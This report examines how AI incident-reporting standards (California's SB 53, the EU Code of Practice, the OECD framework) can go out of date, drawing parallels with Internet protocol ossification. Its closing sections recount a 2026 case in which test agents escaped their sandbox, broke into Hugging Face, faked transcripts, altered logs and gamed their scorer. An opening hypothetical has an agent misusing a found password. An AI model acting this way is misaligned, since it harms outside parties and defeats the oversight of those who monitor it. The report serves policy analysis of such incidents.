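# How AI Audit and Reporting Standards Can Keep Up with Changing AI Capabilities

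## What AI oversight records contain and who sets their form

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence systems produce records that regulators, customers and researchers use to learn what a system is, how it behaves in use and what has gone wrong with it. An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event to an authority after it has happened. A model card is the description that a developer publishes with a model, and it is called a system card when it describes the wider product around the model. An audit log is the list of events that software records while a system runs.

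Governments began to set the form of these records only recently. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. AI systems have changed faster than the rules, so a form drafted for chatbots may now have to cover agents that work unattended for hours on computers belonging to several companies.

### One agent, three records

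Suppose a medical wholesaler runs an AI agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can take actions as well as write text. The wholesaler built the agent on a model rented from a large developer, and uses it to monitor stock levels, email suppliers and place orders. One night a supplier's website rejects an urgent order. The agent finds an employee's password in a shared folder, logs in to the supplier's internal system and moves the order to the front of the queue. Staff notice two days later, and nobody is harmed.

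The developer published the model card months before any of this. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the minimum contents of such a document. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute's text, which lists seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all this in an ordinary model card. None of the seven basic items covers what the model does when it comes across a password, though a careful developer might well include that.

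The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item according to who may see it. Developers should give some items unprompted to firms that build the model into their own systems. Other items go to regulators, and only when the EU's AI Office asks for them.

The audit log records the night's events and their times: the rejected order, the file the agent opened, the login and the change to the queue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sets out what an investigator needs from such records, including how users interacted with the system, what actions agents took and how the agents' tasks or permissions changed. Investigators also need records about the organisation, such as which safeguards it had documented and who approved changes. Much of this is hard to get. In this example the supplier holds half the evidence, and the paper points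 out that no single company sees every signal of harm. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so it is fairly realistic that the wholesaler's staff noticed the problem on day two.

The last type of record is the incident report. SB 53 requires a reporting channel with four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists nine items (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Besides dates, victims and the chain of events, they include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. If the log did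 not keep the inputs, nobody can complete that part of the report.

### The parts of a reporting standard

Whether anyone owes a report about the wholesaler's agent depends on the rule in question. A reporting standard, in the sense used here, is any rule or agreed text that fixes what a record must hold and when somebody must produce it. It has six parts:

- **Coverage** settles which companies or models the standard applies to. It often rests on a threshold, a number such as the computing power used in training.
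- **The trigger** is the condition that must hold before a report is due.
- **The schema** is the fixed list of fields in the record, with the values each field may take.
- **The taxonomy** is the set of categories into which people sort the events.
- **Checking** is the work of whoever reads the record and tests it against other evidence.
- **Revision** is the procedure for changing any of the above.

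Three current texts fill in these parts quite differently: SB 53, the Code of Practice, and a template from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD template.

| Part | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models | Anyone may file |
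| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" to which the model contributed | An incident, or a hazard that could plausibly lead to one |
| Schema | Four fields | Nine items, seven of them due in the first report | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory |
| Taxonomy | Four kinds of incident | Groups of harm, with deadlines of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Menus for severity, harm type, industry and more, most with an "other" option |
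| Checking | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and national authorities | Left to whoever adopts the framework |
| Revision | The legislature, with yearly advice on three definitions | Companies may rely on the Code until a European standard replaces it | Adopters may adjust it, for example by making more fields mandatory |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, to identify seven dimensions of incident reporting systems: the policy goal, who files and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. These dimensions describe the institution around the report. They don't include the form's fields or the procedure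 for revising the form, which are two of the parts that do the most damage when they become outdated.

Their scale for how far a risk has materialised is useful for thinking about triggers, though. It has four stages: a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation (the flaw meets the outside world), a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) and a harm event. The model's tendency to use any password it finds is a hazard. Giving it access to a shared folder full of passwords creates a situation. The login is a near miss, or a harm event if it delayed another customer's urgent delivery. A standard's drafters have to choose where on this scale reporting starts, and that choice determines whether the same night's work is reportable.

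Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report the incident. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or some other harm that has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The wholesaler's agent aimed its deception at a supplier's login page rather than its developer. That example is invented, but the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised similar questions.

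The trigger can fail like this even if the threshold still catches the right companies and the form still has room for the facts, because each part of a standard can go out of date on its own. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less training, models fall below an unchanged computing threshold. A taxonomy can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by technique that predates the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". Checking may lapse if an office staffed to read one-page statements starts to receive the logs of thousands of agents.

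Updating one part of a standard does not update the related parts. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which all concern coverage, but the review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Who sets the form

Legislatures set the broad terms for oversight records. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. Developers and members of the public can now file reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident in its RAISE Act, so both states now share any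 weakness in its wording.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and has two tracks for reporting incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, will report under Article 73, for which the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission published another template for them on 4 November 2025. The wholesaler's agent does not fit neatly into either track, because a general-purpose model did the work inside somebody else's system.

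Much of the detail comes from outside the legislature. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says independent experts prepared the Code; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that signed it. Under Article 55, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, companies may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

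Standards bodies write those technical texts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly issue worldwide standards. CEN and CENELEC, which work together on AI, do the same for Europe. The EU can request harmonised standards from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

Standards for AI audit logs are developing slowly. ISO and IEC are drafting standard 24970, which will include "a supporting information model" for logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. A European draft, EN 18229-1, covers logging for the AI Act and refers to the international text for guidance, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was final. iTeh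 Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption, by which time developers will have released and replaced several generations of models since the first draft.

OECD staff chose the 29 criteria in its template from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. The OECD cannot require anyone to use the template, but it influences bodies that can. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) says that incident monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

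Developers decide more than the laws might suggest. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but they choose their own capability thresholds and criteria for updating it. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public frameworks of eleven developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The survey covered published commitments, so developers' actual practice may be better or worse.

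### Fixed forms and open forms

Whoever sets the form of a record has to choose how much to fix in advance. The first argument for a fixed form is comparability, meaning that records made at different times or by different reporters can be counted together. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity for its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, and it called inconsistent data "meaningless". Fixed fields also help with verifiability, meaning that someone other than the reporter can find out whether a statement is true. An inspector can check "login at 02:14 with an employee's password" against a server log, but has nothing to look up if the record says only "The agent behaved unexpectedly".

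Fixed menus work less well when something new happens. The OECD's form has a menu for the system's level of autonomy, and the wholesaler could tick the highest level and be counted correctly. But the menu for the system's task, which lists forecasting, chatbots and content generation, among others, has no entry for operating another company's software. The most important fact about the night would end up under "other" or in the free description, where a person may read it but a statistical query will not find it. The form does have a field for incidents that arise when several AI systems interact, but both that field and the one for autonomy are optional.

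An open form can record the new fact. A company could tell the whole story of the password in California's "short and plain statement". It could also write only that an automated ordering tool had accessed a partner's system outside its usual workflow, which is true but gives the state almost no information. That would be gaming, which means meeting the letter of a requirement, or arranging to fall outside it, while defeating its purpose. Companies can game fixed forms too, by picking the mildest category that fits, but a wrong tick is a definite claim that someone could later show to be false, and vague prose is much harder to disprove. Outsiders will not be able to check SB 53 reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The public will see anonymised totals from January 2027.

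Honest reporters also struggle with open-ended questions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions, without enough guidance, may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows, and they list the balance between categories and free text as an unsolved problem. Nearly everyone mixes the two. The OECD combines menus with free text, and CSET wants a standard core with room for details specific to each field.

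The EU Code lets companies report in stages. A company files what it knows, states which items it cannot yet answer, updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This works well for facts that arrive late but less well for new kinds of facts, because the final report has to cover the same nine items that the drafters chose in 2025.

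## Ossification in Internet protocols and in reporting rules

Internet engineers faced the problem of formats that cannot change long before AI regulators did. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange, and like a reporting form, it has fixed fields and permitted values. It usually also has extension points, where someone may add new fields, values or types without rewriting the rest. Engineers who try to use an extension point for the first time in years often find that it no longer works.

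A standard ossifies when it can no longer change in practice, even though its text may still permit change, because those who rely on it can handle only its present form. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, collected cases for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the Internet's technical design. They concluded that careful drafting does not prevent ossification, and that regular use is almost the only way to keep extension points usable.

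### How an unused option stops working

The best-documented case of ossification is in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a browser connects to a website, it sends the number of the newest TLS version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version that both support. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that TLS 1.0 is numbered 3.1 and TLS 1.2 is numbered 3.3. A server that supports only TLS 1.0 should therefore answer 3.3 with 3.1, and the connection then uses TLS 1.0.

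Suppose a programmer gets this wrong and writes a server that disconnects whenever it receives a number above 3.1. The server works as long as every browser sends 3.1, so the programmer sees no error and customers install the product. Years later, a browser maker releases a version that sends 3.3, and the faulty servers disconnect. To users, the new browser seems to have broken a website that worked yesterday. The browser maker did nothing wrong, but it can't repair other people's servers, and it will lose users if it goes ahead alone.

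This is roughly what happened with TLS 1.2. Browser makers had browsers retry failed connections with older and older versions until one worked. This kept the websites reachable, but it also let an attacker fake a connection failure and push a browser down to SSLv3, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s. In October 2014 a researcher published POODLE, a serious flaw in SSLv3 that made this trick dangerous. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, by which time most owners of faulty servers had fixed them.

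The designers of TLS 1.3 therefore assumed that servers could now cope with a new version number. But in many Internet scans, over 3% of servers still disconnected when they received 3.4. The designers decided that browsers would keep sending 3.3 in the version field and list the versions they actually supported in a separate extension, which most servers handled correctly.

### What the TLS 1.3 trials measured

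When Chrome and Firefox tried the new protocol on some of their users in February 2017, connections still failed far more often than expected. The main cause this time was middleboxes, which are devices or programs, such as corporate firewalls, that sit between the two ends of a connection and inspect or alter the traffic. Middlebox developers had tested their products against the traffic they saw, which had looked much the same for twenty years.

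The browser makers then tried disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. They restored several obsolete fields because some middleboxes rejected connections without them. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) called such changes "a bit annoying but basically superficial", since they left the cryptography unchanged. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) later reported the Firefox results, which the table combines with Sullivan's figures.

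| Trial | TLS 1.2 failures | TLS 1.3, undisguised | TLS 1.3, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, first trial | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, first trial | 2.2% | 3.9% | not tested |
| Chrome, later trial | 1.4% | not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox, later trial | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The later Firefox trial gives the clearest comparison. About 160,800 users' browsers tried each of the three variants five times, and a variant counted as failing only if all five attempts failed. Undisguised TLS 1.3 had a failure rate about 1.3 percentage points higher than TLS 1.2, while the disguised version's rate was not significantly higher. The rates depend on which users are sampled, though. Facebook had found almost no extra failures, and Rescorla noted that the companies had used different methods and mixes of mobile, desktop and corporate users.

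Some engineers objected to the disguise because they thought a success rate above 90% was good enough to proceed and that the makers of faulty equipment should adapt, but it was adopted anyway. Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 turned on TLS 1.3 for everyone, and its share of connections to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% in May 2018. Sullivan considers the old version field beyond repair.

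Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced one of the faults to Canon printers, whose encryption library used extension number 40 for an experimental feature. The TLS 1.3 designers had assigned the same number to an essential part of the new protocol. A Cisco firewall removed some unfamiliar items from a browser's message but passed others along, so the server received an offer to use TLS 1.3, which the firewall could not support.

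### The same fault in other protocols

Every packet of Internet data starts with a version number. Engineers introducing version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6) found they could not rely on this number over Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, partly because of how existing network devices behaved. They instead used a new value of the EtherType, a field that marks what kind of data an Ethernet message carries. Many other protocols already used that field, so equipment had to handle different values.

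A field can have several permitted values and still ossify if the list stays the same for long enough. Thomson and Pauly report that some TLS software broke when new values appeared in the list of signature methods. Another TLS field, which names the website a user wants, could in principle hold several types of name. Standards writers defined only one type, the domain name, and engineers have given up hope of adding a second.

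Email and Internet telephony messages both use a list of named header fields. Email software generally skips headers it does not recognise, so people can easily add new ones. Many Internet calls set up with SIP, the Session Initiation Protocol, pass through intermediaries that handle each side of the call separately and generally do not ignore unknown fields, so new fields do not reliably reach the other end. The call may still connect, but the new feature is unavailable until somebody updates the intermediary.

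In the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, adding a new type of record once took years of coordination, so people put new kinds of information into the free-text record instead, including the rules for which servers may send a domain's email. People filling in the OECD's form may use its "other" option in the same way. In both cases, the entries become harder to count later.

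A small failure rate can stop a change. TCP Fast Open, a method for starting connections more quickly, depended on nearly every network path accepting it. Very few paths failed to accept it, but they were enough to prevent its deployment. Multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes, was easier to deploy because a connection that meets an obstacle continues without the extra routes.

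Software can also come to depend on properties that aren't listed as fields, such as a message's length. Encryption designed to resist future quantum computers is replacing older methods, and it makes a browser's opening message too long for one packet. Ahmad (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* that 0.02% of the servers scanned consistently failed when the message arrived in two pieces and always succeeded when it fitted in one. Long messages had been so rare that some programmers assumed they never occurred. An incident database with a 500-character description box would create a similar hidden limit.

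### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to make everyday work depend on the extension point. Email cannot function without header fields, and new ones appear regularly, so a program that mishandles them fails quickly and visibly. Thomson and Pauly point out that a rate of change that protects one protocol may be too slow for another. Software may still break on an unusual use if the range of possible uses is narrow.

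Where real changes are too rare, engineers can simulate them. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserved sets of values that will never be given a meaning. A browser picks some at random and adds them to the options it offers. Correct servers ignore them, so a faulty server fails at once, before its mistake can spread. Servers must treat the reserved values like any other unknown value. If a connection fails, browsers should not retry without the reserved values, because that would hide the fault.

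This technique, called grease after the idea of a rusted joint, tests only a small part of what a real change needs. It cannot test the old TLS version field, because a browser sends only its highest number there and has no list to add to. It also missed the Canon printers' fault, which appeared only with number 40. Pardue (2023), in *Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability*, warns that if senders always pick the same reserved value, developers may write receivers that expect only that value. Even well-chosen values cannot replace real use of the extension point.

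Designers can also declare invariants, the parts of a standard that will never change, so that everyone knows the rest may change. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, has a separate document that lists its invariants and gives examples of false assumptions people might make based on its first version. The list helps only if developers respect it. An incident report format might have three invariants: a unique number, a filing date and the name of the reporter. Its drafters could also warn software developers not to assume, for example, that every incident involves exactly one model.

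Having fewer extension points also helps, because each gets more use. Sullivan repeats the advice of Adam Langley, the engineer behind the rust metaphor, to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". Google followed a similar principle when it replaced Kyber, an experimental encryption method, with its standardised successor in Chrome. It chose not to support both at once, partly because keeping Kyber risked ossification around a method that was never a standard (Google, 2024).

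Faults also need to reach somebody who can fix them. When Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, tested an early quantum-resistant method, its engineers turned it on only for websites whose names fitted a distinctive pattern, at one stage every domain starting with the letter "a". If users complained about sites that fitted the pattern, engineers could suspect the new method. The test uncovered bugs in Fortigate network devices. Without some such arrangement, developers tend to work around each other's errors. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) explain in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that new software must then imitate or tolerate the old mistakes to work at all. They distinguish this from proper extensibility, where the standard specifies in advance how to handle an unfamiliar item.

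#### The 2019 DNS flag day

Engineers have restored a blocked extension point on a large scale at least once. DNS gained an extension mechanism, EDNS, in 1999, as APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) recounts. Some servers did not respond to queries that used it, so developers of DNS software added a workaround that retried without the extension. The workaround slowed DNS for everyone else and gave the owners of faulty servers no reason to fix them. Several major software makers and operators agreed to remove it, starting on 1 February 2019.

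Three months before the flag day, a test of 23 million domains suggested that the share of unreachable domains would rise from 14.9% to 20.6%. Špaček and Surý (2019) also found in *DNS flag days (plural!)* that ten hosting providers accounted for about 85% of the expected breakage, so persuading a handful of companies to act would prevent most of it. ISC, which develops DNS software, reported that firewalls almost always caused the most serious fault. More than 96% of the million most popular sites had already passed ISC's basic tests in early 2017. Progress on the last few per cent was very slow until January 2019, when the approaching deadline sped it up.

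Most affected domains were fixed before the change, the rest were largely unused, and Špaček and Surý reported no measurable problems afterwards. In New Zealand, where over 8,000 domains were at risk at the start, InternetNZ's *DNS Flag day, the aftermath* shows that the share passing every test rose from 35% to over 70%. But the repair came twenty years after the mechanism was introduced, required enormous coordination and permanently cut off a few servers.

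### Possible middleboxes in AI oversight

In AI oversight, a middlebox would be anything between a company and the reader of its report that can handle only the current version of the form. The receiving agency's database could be one. If California added a fifth field to its incident form and the state's database had no column for it, staff would have to drop the answer or paste it somewhere else. A company's compliance software could also block changes by refusing to submit a report whose category is not on its list. Copied laws can have a similar effect, because New York's definition of a critical safety incident will not change when California's does.

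In Europe, reports of serious AI incidents go to several bodies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, explains that a provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while other providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. A new reporting field would have to work in each body's database before anyone could count the answers across Europe. SIP developers face the same difficulty with intermediaries, which slows the spread of new features.

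At present, though, people do much of this work by hand. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) observes that two well-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, rely on manual data entry. Someone who encounters an unfamiliar kind of incident can at least read the description and ask a colleague. The paper calls for automated tools to check whether reports use the standard definitions and categories. Such tools would reduce careless errors, but they could also reject a category created after the tools were built.

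*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) also calls for wide adoption of one schema and for links to automated reporting tools. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) asks policymakers to standardise taxonomies and calls for reports in near real time, which would probably require software to both send and receive them. These requests are sensible because manual entry will not keep up with a large volume of reports. But meeting them would also create the conditions in which protocols ossified, with many programs written by different people and all tested against a form that has never changed.

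### Where the comparison fails

Reporting faults are harder to notice than protocol faults. When a faulty middlebox broke a TLS 1.3 connection, the web page did not load and somebody complained. But if a database discards a new field, the company still gets its receipt and the agency gets a report that looks complete. SIP is the closer parallel, and it suggests that regulators should compare what a company sent with what the final reader received.

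Reports of serious incidents are also rare. Firefox could test 160,800 users in about a week, whereas a state may receive only a few reports of critical safety incidents in a year. Regular use is the best protection for an extension point, but a form for rare events is seldom used. A new field might therefore get its first real test in the report that matters most. Drills with invented incidents would help.

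Those drills would need more care than grease does. A browser can send meaningless values because the server ignores them, but an agency that kept invented incidents would corrupt its own statistics. Marking them as tests would prevent this, but software might then treat marked reports differently from real ones, which Benjamin's rules forbid. The agency could process test reports like real ones and remove them only before counting.

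The largest difference is motive. Thomson and Pauly limit their analysis to cases where nobody deliberately blocks an extension, and they mostly blame mistakes and neglect. That assumption does not always hold even for the Internet, where some router operators deliberately blocked unwanted features. It is much less likely to hold for a regulated company. If a new reporting field would require a developer to disclose its agents' use of stolen passwords, the developer has a reason to say that its systems cannot handle the field, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether that is true.

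Protocol remedies were not designed for companies that resist change deliberately. Grease exposes software that fails by accident, but a company that wants to fail can pass the test and still object to the real change. The flag day is still a useful model because it shifted the consequences of non-compliance onto those who had not complied. Server owners who ignored the deadline risked losing visitors. A company that ignores a new reporting field loses nothing unless a regulator rejects the report or imposes a penalty.

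Encryption is the remedy for ossification that transfers least well to AI reporting, because auditors need to read the information it would hide. QUIC's designers encrypted much of the information that middleboxes used to read so that the devices could not come to depend on it. *Observability for Post-Quantum TLS Readiness* (2026) tested how well inspectors could tell which connections used quantum-resistant encryption. A tool that inspected passing traffic detected none of the 23 test runs that used TLS 1.3. Probing the servers directly did confirm support for the new methods, so checking is still possible, but it has to be done at the endpoints and requires access to them. For AI audit logs, the endpoints belong to the companies under audit.

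Regulators, unlike Internet engineers, can order a change. Browser makers had to worry about losing users to competitors, but a law can require every company to adopt a new form on the same day. That removes much of the coordination problem, provided the agency's own systems are ready. Thomson and Schinazi note that their advice on maintaining protocols applies only where people can update the software, so it would be of little use to an agency that cannot alter its database without a new contract.

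### Other reasons a rule stays the same

Not every outdated rule has ossified. Suppose California added unauthorised access to another company's computers to its list of critical safety incidents, which would cover the wholesaler's agent. If companies and the state could handle the new reports without difficulty, the old definition was merely obsolete, and rewriting it was enough to fix the problem.

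If the legislature never passed the amendment, the problem would be slow lawmaking, even if every database already had a column for the new incidents. Ossification would occur only if the amendment passed but the state's software had no code for those incidents and companies kept filing them under the old headings.

Lock-in is a different problem, in which people can understand the new form but have invested so much in the old one that they cannot easily leave it. TLS 1.3 dropped an old method of signing the handshake. Some organisations had software that supported the new version but could not move to it because their keys were older. *Legacy PKCS #1 Code Points for TLS 1.3* (Benjamin and Popov, 2026) brought the method back for clients' keys, but recommended leaving it off by default and kept the ban for servers.

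Thomson and Schinazi warn that when nobody updates an official specification, existing software often becomes a substitute standard, quirks included. Similarly, if a legislature leaves a reporting form unchanged for ten years, AI developers can come to treat it as permanent.

By this test, the gap in SB 53's definition is a case of obsolescence, and an amendment would probably fix it. Ossification is a greater danger for technical standards still being written, because software will read and write the records they define from the start. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists several protocols under development for communication between agents. Their designers can still require the first products to handle unfamiliar fields, and test that they do, before anyone has a large installed base to protect.

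## Incident definitions that miss new kinds of event

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when a real case tested its definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", but California's emergency services office concluded that the company did not have to report it to the state.

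### The July 2026 breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives a model a piece of software to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. The testers wanted to see the models' full ability, so they turned off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. They relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers whose only internet access was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

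The first warning signs came in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in the package service. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the open internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity that month, but the people who later led the security response did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July, incidentally erasing the agents' messages, and resumed testing. Agents had a new message board running the same day.

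On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also moved through OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the breach the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other online services.

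The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). They most commonly joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how well the company's safeguards had worked.

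The day before it acknowledged the breach, OpenAI had described a similar case in which another unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own shortly afterwards. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those cases either, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mandatory reports did not bring such incidents to light. The public learned of them from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, as GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out.

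### California's definition, condition by condition

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied SB 53 to the breach. The table follows the paper's analysis and the statute's text, and assumes that the models were large enough for the law to cover.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The July breach |
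|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Someone died or suffered bodily injury as a result | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a model | Someone died or suffered bodily injury as a result | Control arguably lost, but nobody was hurt |
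| Deception of the developer | Deceptive techniques that subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

California's drafters anticipated this kind of event. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must arise from one of three kinds of conduct, and two of them describe the July breach quite well: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The breach fell outside the definition because the law also requires enormous damage.

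The loss-of-control category was also once wider. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury. Under the earlier wording, loss of control was enough by itself, and OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that it had kept control of 700 agents attacking another company. So the gap results partly from a political choice. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

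The remaining possibility is deception, but each of its conditions is open to argument. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR investigation later found that they had. Agents worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, and this kind of faking appeared in more than 7% of the transcripts examined. Some also tried to alter logs. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the fakes the investigators saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice. The agents were usually trying to fool the automatic scorer. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether fooling a developer's scoring program counts as deceiving the developer.

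The condition about tests is easier to satisfy. The law's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

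They consider the final condition, materially greater catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the breach cost little money and was far from causing mass injury. But in August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That is at least some evidence of increased risk, though a lawyer could reply that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases risk a little.

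The state reached its conclusion before most of this evidence came out. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI and METR published their findings 16 days later. Illinois and New York use California's definition, so the same event would raise the same doubts there.

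A different answer would not have produced much information anyway. Arnold and Llerena list what a useful report would need to explain, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. None of California's four fields specifically requires these details, although a conscientious company could include some of them in the short statement.

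### Europe's definition

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties or dollars. As quoted in a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
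- serious harm to property or the environment

The July breach could fit one of the last two. Agents took some private data, which might breach fundamental-rights law, and they compromised another company's servers, which might count as serious harm to property. Whether the harm was "serious" is a matter of judgement. DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

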